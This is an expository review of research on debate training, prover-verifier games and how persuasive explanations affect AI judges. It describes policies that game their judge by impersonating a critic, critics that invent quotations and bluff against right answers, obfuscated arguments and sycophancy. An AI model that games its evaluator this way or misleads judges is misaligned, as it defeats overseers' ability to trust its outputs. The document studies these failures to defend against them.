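*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. Discussing personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot consistently made people feel good in the moment, but did not increase their intellectual humility or their connection to people in their lives. These discussions also changed how people approached their close relationships. If such changes made people appreciate agreement more, a sycophantic policy trained on their ratings would receive higher ratings. The studies measured the effect on people but did not retrain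 a chatbot on their later feedback.

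## Giving the evaluator an opposing speaker: debate training

Users who rate a chatbot's reply usually hear only one side, and the training rewards no one for pointing out the reply's mistakes. Debate training keeps the reward for persuasion but adds an opposing speaker, which gets more reward when the first speaker fails to convince the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that people cannot judge unaided.

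### The game and its main assumption

In the original game, two AI systems each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on vacation, one might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only the points in dispute, so it can stay short even when a full comparison would be very long.

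The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose a player claims there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The player must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to divide again. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can settle the debate by checking whether it is prime.

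Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play lets a judge who makes no mistakes, but can only do quick checks, settle any question in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

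In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, it recognized 59.4 percent of digits by itself and 88.9 percent when an honest and a dishonest player took turns revealing pixels. Neither player could fake a pixel, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance. Debate depends on some evidence that the players cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two players cannot usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin.

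They concede that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. But rewarding both players for seeming honest could be worse, because the players could then agree on the same lie.

Without an opposing speaker, true claims may be little more persuasive than false ones. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI assistant was equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident of the truth. The advantage of true claims was also smaller for AI systems than for human persuaders, perhaps because AI systems were more persuasive in general.

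### Persuasive speakers with and without an opponent

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with a single speaker, or "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. A talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the single speaker as a stand-in for RLHF. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The speakers could read the story but the judges could not, and each question had two possible answers. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

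| Who argued | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 60% |
| One speaker | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing speakers | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing one. Judges became less accurate when they heard one speaker and more accurate when they heard two. Selection helped a single speaker more when it defended the wrong answer. In debates, the speaker defending the right answer had an advantage, which grew as both speakers became more persuasive.

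In the debates, software marked which quotations appeared in the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a tool, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. They also limited debaters to 150 words per turn, partly because model judges favor longer arguments.

These results come from selecting arguments, which changes a speaker's behavior much less than training does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions, which made judges more accurate. But in both experiments, the speakers had information that the judge lacked. The evidence that debate helps is weaker when the judge has the same information but is less capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier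 work in similar settings found little or no benefit.

### Training a policy against its own critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate in this harder setting, with speakers that trained against the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human evaluator. Their policy was a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the unseen competition maths problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

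The same policy wrote a solution as the generator and argued against it as the critic. The judge read both and decided, eight separate times, whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to measure accuracy but not to reward either speaker.

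They measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let a be the policy's accuracy, T and F the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and P its overall acceptance rate. Then

MCC = (T − F) · √(a(1 − a) / (P(1 − P)))

so the MCC is the judge's discrimination, T − F, multiplied by a scaling factor. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 78 percent of the time, and its MCC is 0.44. If the policy learns to get 27 of the wrong answers accepted, the verdicts are still correct 66 percent of the time because most answers are right, but the MCC falls to zero.

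In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined, much as Wang found with weak judges. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. These were the highest accuracies on unseen problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
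| Exact checking against the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the difference between the baseline and exact checking. The stability is probably more useful than the extra 2 points, because on a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop training.

Some of that stability may come from slower training, which would also delay exploitation of the judge. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, to keep the training of two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. The results combine three baseline runs and four debate runs, with only one run for exact checking. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the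 same problem as independent.

The solutions themselves are clearer evidence that the critic changed what the policy learned. In the baseline, the policy began to add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary could type the remaining letters in a pile. The policy answered 128 and added that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the debate version). The judge accepted this, although the correct answer is 704.

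The policy did not develop these habits in debate, although it still took unjustified shortcuts. In one example, it found a minimum by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive roots at a certain value. The critic objected that the equation had only one real root there, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the solution.

Learning to exploit the judge also generalized more easily than learning mathematics. The gap in reward between training and unseen problems was much smaller with the judge than with exact checking. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

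### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. They also tried a longer debate in which the generator replied to the critique. Both the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy held up best with the reply, less well with only a critique, and worst with no critic. With the reply, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary tests, the reply did not help the normal judge, which was already holding up well.

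The arguments were often bad. When the weakened judge saw only a critique, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The generator's replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations. But when the judge also saw the reply, it paid more attention to the mathematics, perhaps because the critic and generator now contradicted each other about something it could check in the solution.

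Debate also withstood some bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give convincing wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because that earned more reward. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same.

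### A critic that learns to mislead

The results with the normal judge depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, that has the same title as the paper. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. But a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that speakers in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

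The limits did not make the critic honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but late in training it rarely conceded. It learned the same behavior when instructed to argue against every solution. The critic raised doubts about the wording of problems, such as whether a number was supposed to be real or complex. It occasionally won some of the eight verdicts this way, but seldom a majority.

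Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard false criticism as acceptable in principle, because the developer discards the critiques and keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. But the same model serves as both generator and critic, so the model that users receive has also practiced misleading a judge. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate affects deception more broadly.

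Another experiment casts doubt on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. However, the test was harder than ordinary refutation because the critic also had to defend right answers.

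### When false criticism pays

The payoffs explain why the critic learns to attack right answers. Its average reward is

1 − r = 1 − [a · T + (1 − a) · F]

The critic can increase its reward by lowering F, by exposing wrong answers, or by lowering T, by getting right answers rejected. When the generator is right 75 percent of the time, a critic that got every wrong answer rejected and no right answer rejected would earn only 0.25. To earn more, it must mislead the judge into rejecting right answers. The most an honest critic can earn falls further as the generator improves. Irving and colleagues' original game avoids this particular pressure because both players may choose the right answer, so nobody has to argue against it.

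These invented figures for a 75 percent accurate generator show how the critic's reward can diverge from its usefulness:

| Effect of the critique | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's discrimination | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.15 |
| Exposes real errors | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 0.25 |
| Bluffs that work equally well on right and wrong answers | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.55 |
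| Bluffs that almost always work | 5% | 2% | 3 points | 0.96 |

The second and third rows differ only in how many right answers the judge accepts, but the critic's reward is more than twice as high in the third. If bluffs lower T and F equally, the generator still gains T − F from being right, so it can keep improving even as the judge rejects more right answers. If bluffs almost always work, the generator gets almost no reward whether it is right or wrong, so it learns little about mathematics from the reward. That would fit the collapse in the runs without word limits.

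An experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work fits the third row. Its researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but the judge rejected a growing share of right answers because the critic attacked them in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model had nearly mastered the problems before training, which they think is why the other researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

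Competition therefore favors the truth when a valid objection moves the judge more than an invented one does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions for this, based on experiments with programming and visual puzzles. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust. When the judge relies on the critic's confidence, the debate adds a second source of induced error, this time mostly false negatives. The speakers also need to be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger speaker could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to use the same model in both roles.

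A fixed critic could not learn new bluffs, but it is unclear whether it would help enough. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment that imitated training by selecting the best of many samples. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic too added little. In their own preliminary training runs, however, neither a fixed critic nor allowing draws did better than having no critic. Selection puts much less pressure on the judge than training does, which could explain the difference.

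### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate may fail even with two skilled speakers and a careful judge if the honest speaker knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people playing the dishonest side could often construct such arguments, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to say which. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, the opponent could always point to the half with the wrong count.

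Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they found less obvious cases in physics questions. The dishonest debater builds one by defending an answer with a plausible claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the argument contains many steps, at least one of which is false, and neither side knows which.

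Checking steps at random seldom helps. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The judge also cannot reject every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that some step must be wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. One debater (the prover) still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the other (the estimator) now estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to contest one of those estimates. A prover that cannot tell which claim is false cannot reliably show that an estimate is wrong, so it no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

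The guarantee requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. A chain of 1,000 steps that fails if any one of them is false is not stable. The protocol can therefore stop a dishonest prover from winning with such a chain, but it may also stop an honest prover from establishing a true answer that has no more stable argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning on long reading tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

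In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) argues that a developer would have to establish an AI's skill at debate and its honesty separately. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developer would need to show that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, and that it will not become much less honest once in use. Because a mostly honest agent could still give some false answers, its work would also have to be able to tolerate them.

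## Whether a persuasive explanation of a correct answer is an induced error

The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. A persuasive explanation with no opponent instead makes the evaluator more likely to accept both. If it gets a wrong answer accepted, it has induced an error. The case is less clear when the answer is right but the evaluator would have rejected it without the explanation.

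Suppose an evaluator sees a set of answers on their own and accepts 70 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It then sees the same answers with explanations in one of two styles. Style A is fluent and confident, while style B sets out working that the evaluator can check. These invented figures show the results:

| | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% | 85% |
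| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 49% | 15% |
| Correct verdicts if 80% of answers are right | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| Correct verdicts if 20% of answers are right | 70% | 58% | 85% |

The two styles have exactly the same effect on right answers, so looking only at right answers gives no reason to prefer style B.

### No, because the verdict is right

An induced error is a mistake, and accepting a right answer isn't one. By that definition, an explanation that gets a right answer accepted prevents a false rejection. If 80 of 100 answers are right, style A prevents 12 false rejections and adds about 4 false approvals, which looks like a net benefit.

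Leaving persuasiveness out of the reward isn't safe either. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. Evaluators may well reject a right answer with unreadable working, and a clearer explanation would help them see that it is right.

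Some explanations lead evaluators to reject correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They kept the recommendations and reviews the same but varied the assistant's account of how it had chosen. The models caught at least 99 percent of the planted errors at every level of detail, but as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 percent. The stated reason for many of these rejections was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described, and labeling the reviews reduced the problem without removing it. The rejection rates of the two most advanced models barely changed.

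These false rejections are induced errors in the ordinary sense, so it would be odd to object to an explanation that prevents them.

### Yes, because the verdict may be right by luck

Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. The person's belief is true only by luck, and most philosophers would not call it knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed asking whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false, as someone relying on a stopped clock would.

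We can test an evaluator the same way, by replacing the right answer with a wrong one explained in the same style and checking whether the evaluator still approves. If it does, its approval of the right answer did not depend on the answer being right.

Almost any imperfect evaluator would fail this test, though, if it were applied strictly. The one in the example approves 30 percent of wrong answers that come with no explanation, and 15 percent even when they come with a style B explanation. It makes more sense to treat luck as a matter of degree and ask how often the evaluator's approvals are right. If 80 percent of answers are right, 90 percent of the approved answers with no explanation are right, compared with 87 percent in style A and 96 percent in style B. So style A produces more correct verdicts overall than giving no explanation, but each approval is slightly less trustworthy.

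The test also depends on what counts as the same presentation, because the exact words of an explanation rarely fit another answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* included a control that paired answers with explanations written for other questions in the same field. All 14 judges became more inclined to reject, and the rate at which they rejected right answers was 30.7 points higher than with no explanation. The judges evidently noticed whether an explanation fitted the answer. But a language model's ability to write a fitting explanation carries over from right answers to wrong ones.

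### Persuasion with true reasons can still manipulate

Philosophers who study persuasion also deny that a good outcome settles whether someone was manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons. In one of its examples, patients may be more willing to have an operation if told it has a 90 percent survival rate than if told it has a 10 percent fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating the patient, even if the surgeon is steering the patient towards the best choice.

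Every answer has some tone and length, but choosing them for their effect on the evaluator is different from merely having them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in reply to the defense that the surgeon has to phrase the risk somehow. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Training selects tone and length for their effect on the evaluator, without anyone intending it, because it reinforces whatever earns approval.

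A speaker can manipulate a listener even with a sound argument, by filtering the evidence. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna trying to persuade Bob of a view that she sincerely and reasonably holds. She knows of a fact that Bob would count against it, thinks he would be wrong to do so, and doesn't mention it. Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right, because Bob did not agree to her filtering the evidence and would want to weigh it himself. This objection is much weaker when the listener knows the speaker is an advocate, as a judge in a debate does.

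Whether Anna wrongs Bob is a separate question from whether Bob's verdict is an error. If Anna is reliably right, Bob will be too, however badly she treats him. An explanation given in good faith can still mislead. Breakey's case matters for training because Anna treats Bob badly only when promoting views she has good reason to believe, whereas a policy that learns to leave out whatever lowers approval may do so whether its answer is right or wrong.

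### It depends on discrimination and the threshold

A third answer looks at what a style does to right and wrong answers together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates two things that a style can change. The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of merit, and that the evaluator accepts if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is called the criterion, c. If T and F are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then

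d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(T) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A lower c means a more lenient evaluator.

With no explanation, the evaluator in the example has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. Style A lowers c to −0.51 and leaves d′ almost unchanged at 1.06, so it only moves the threshold. Style B raises d′ to 2.07 and leaves c at 0.

The simpler measure of discrimination, T − F, falls from 40 to 36 points with style A, even though d′ is unchanged. The gap shrinks because the two acceptance rates get closer together as both approach 100 percent. If the evaluator accepted 95 percent of wrong answers, a d′ of 1.05 would mean accepting 99.6 percent of right ones, a difference of less than 5 points. Distinguishing a threshold shift from a change in d′ helps find the cause of a problem, but a large enough threshold shift can remove nearly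 all the reward for being right.

A lower threshold is sometimes an improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If 80 percent of answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold (c) for the evaluator in the example is about −1.3, which is more lenient than with style A. The evaluator would then give correct verdicts 82 percent of the time. But it could make this change without any explanation from the policy. A developer who wants more leniency can instruct the evaluator accordingly, without rewarding a policy for sounding convincing. Style B makes the evaluator better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which no change of threshold could do.

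A persuasive explanation that gets a correct answer accepted does not induce an error in that verdict. The style is a problem if it also makes the evaluator more likely to accept wrong answers, and we can't tell from a single verdict whether it does.

### Most explanations resemble style A

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough*, judges checked answers to questions about images, and ordinary explanations misled them about as much as persuasive ones. On average, ordinary explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 57.6 to 70.3 percent, and of right answers nearly as much, from 76.7 to 87.4 percent. The judges' criterion (their threshold for accepting an answer) fell by 0.39, while the average change in d′ (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) was too small to distinguish from zero.

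By these averages, explanations would appear to help the judges in a test where 80 percent of the answers were right, raising correct verdicts from 70 to 76 percent. In a test where only 20 percent were right, explanations would lower correct verdicts from 49 to 41 percent.

The same explanations can help one judge tell right answers from wrong ones and make another more likely to accept both. With ordinary explanations, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5 percent, up from 28.1) and fewer right ones (16.7 percent, down from 22.6), much as it did with style B. Gemma 3-12B rejected far fewer of both. Luna's improvement did not hold on a second set of questions, where Luna, like Gemma, accepted more wrong answers.

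Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical other models rated an explanation did not correlate with how much it reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers. For example, threats reduced rejection by 15.2 points and dense information by 14.4. Filtering out pushy language would therefore probably not help much. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, though it did not help every judge.

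Experiments on people give similar but less certain results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's predictions, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected persuasion to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The most persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them exaggerated.

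In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This need not lower accuracy, because GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time. If people followed right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a change, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that explanations are harmless.

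In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use a verdict or say the claim needed more research. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain.

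| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The differences in use between the groups were not statistically significant, and d′ was nearly the same in all three. Of the people without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one. The explanations may have saved people some reading without making them worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

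Warren and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance to easy access to evidence. That is plausible, since few people in earlier experiments clicked on the links to outside sources they were given. But every group in this study had the evidence, so the study cannot show what effect the explanations would have had without it.

Reading the explanation instead of the evidence is risky when the explanation is wrong. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they decided whether to accept changes to a work schedule. When given explanations, people looked less at the schedule but accepted the advice about as often.

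### A measure that counts wrong answers separately

An evaluator who accepts every answer will have high accuracy if most of the model's answers are right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem, called balanced verifiability. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation. These judgments divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Balanced verifiability is the rater's accuracy after seeing the explanations, averaged equally across the four groups.

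In the example with two styles, suppose style A only turns rejections into acceptances. Suppose style B does the same for right answers but only turns acceptances into rejections for wrong ones. The rater's accuracy with explanations would then be as follows:

| Group | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted when alone | 100% | 100% |
| Right answers rejected when alone | 50% | 50% |
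| Wrong answers rejected when alone | 73% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted when alone | 0% | 50% |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.56 | 0.75 |

An explanation that changed no verdicts would score 0.5, as would one that got everything accepted. Style A scores only slightly better than either.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on answers to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6 percent correctly without an explanation and 80.9 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Language models judging without reasoning improved from 55.0 to 84.8 percent when they saw explanations. But they reached 85.0 percent without explanations if they could reason first, so the explanations mainly replaced reasoning the judges could have done themselves.

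The researchers then used language models as raters to follow two small models through training. Accuracy rose greatly, while balanced verifiability changed little and in some cases fell after preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models prefer. On grade-school maths, when raters had accepted one model's wrong answer without an explanation, they corrected themselves with the explanation 71.7 percent of the time before preference training and 60.2 percent afterward.

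Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. But unlike Wen and colleagues, they did not limit the comparison to questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the remaining mistakes may just have been harder to spot.

Their attempts to improve explanations support the distinction between the two styles more directly, because they kept each answer fixed. Rewriting explanations in a more structured, professional or simple style lowered the measure for all three models on grade-school maths and had mixed effects elsewhere. Adding expressions of doubt where a model was least confident hardly helped, because the models' confidence often did not indicate when they were wrong.

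Adding information did help. On maths problems, a model compared each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements, which raised the measure by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. Both methods gave raters a reason to treat right and wrong answers differently, as style B does.

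### Approval alone favors style A

The earlier formula for a policy's expected reward, a · T + (1 − a) · F with a as its accuracy, gives these results for the example:

| Share of answers that are right | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

Style A earns the most reward in both cases, although style B always produces better verdicts. When most answers are wrong, style B earns less than giving no explanation, because it exposes mistakes that the evaluator would have missed. A policy that could tell when it was wrong would have the most reason to avoid style B.

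Most of the reward for using style A can also come from right answers. If 80 percent of answers are right, style A adds 15.8 points to the approval rate, of which 12 come from right answers, where approval is the correct verdict, and 3.8 from wrong ones. But a policy often doesn't know whether its answer is right, and a style learned on one question tends to carry over to others. The reward for style A on right answers therefore makes the policy more likely to use it on wrong answers too, where it raises the approval rate from 30 to 49 percent.

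An audit that counted only the extra false approvals during training would capture less than a quarter of the reinforcement for the style. It would miss the effect entirely if the policy was trained on questions it always answered correctly and was then given harder ones in deployment.

In style B, a right answer gets 0.70 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.36 in style A, so a policy that already uses style B has a stronger incentive to be right. The difficulty is getting the policy to adopt style B. Developers could require a format that exposes mistakes, or have the judge commit to its own answer before reading the explanation, so that the explanation has less influence. They could also change the reward to penalize convincing explanations of wrong answers.

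### Training explanations that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues tried this last approach with a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role.

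The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject wrong solutions, even from a prover trying to fool it (soundness). It cannot meet both conditions just by becoming more lenient, because it would then accept more wrong solutions too.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to distinguish right from wrong solutions by provers from all earlier rounds, including sneaky ones. The prover then trains against the new verifier. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score for that problem and role. The helpful prover's reward is

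- V′ if the solution is right and scores above average
- −V′ if it is wrong and scores above average
- −1 if it scores average or below

The sneaky prover gets the same rewards with right and wrong reversed. If the helpful prover writes a right solution and a wrong one that both score 0.8 above average, they earn 0.8 and −0.8, whereas ordinary training on approval would reward both equally. The opposite rewards only partly stop success on right answers from reinforcing a style on wrong ones. A wrong solution with a V′ of 0.2 loses 0.2, while an unconvincing one loses 1, so a helpful prover that cannot find the right answer may still do better by being mildly convincing.

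The researchers prioritized convincingness in the reward because this worked better than putting correctness first. They suspect that when correctness came first, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

Over successive rounds, verifiers generally became harder to fool, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People who had played no part in the training and had 45 seconds per solution also judged its work more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

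In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. A lower threshold for accepting solutions could explain both this decline and the improvement on helpful solutions, if the helpful solutions that people saw were mostly right. Measuring how often people accepted right and wrong solutions from the same prover would show whether they had become better at telling them apart.

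The method needs an answer key during training, because the rewards depend on which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which they retrained each round with the answer key. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but another flawed pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

Making solutions clear also lowered accuracy. The prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing.

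In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0 percent of test problems, the translated solutions on 56.9 percent, and their version of the original game on 22.3 percent. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

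## What the cases share and which form of Goodhart's law fits each

Random flips are the only errors in this table that no policy can induce. Each of the others depends on something the policy writes, does or leaves out.

| Case | Who errs | What sets off the error | Can the policy produce it? | What happened | Goodhart form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips and leaky tests | A program | Chance, or a gap in the tests | Flips no, gaps only task by task | Slower learning, inflated training reward | Regressional |
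| Triggers in arithmetic | A program with planted faults | A word such as "python" | Yes | Plateau or collapse | Causal |
| Judges without an answer key | A language model | Tidy working around a wrong answer | Yes | Acceptance rose, accuracy did not | Causal |
| RLHF on reading and programming | People short of time | Invented evidence, tangled code | Yes | People accepted more wrong answers | Causal, and extremal for code |
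| Partial views | A person with one camera or a log | Something out of view | Yes | Failures looked like successes | Causal |
| Users' approval | Users | Flattery, goodbyes | Yes | More approval, worse replies | Causal, then extremal |
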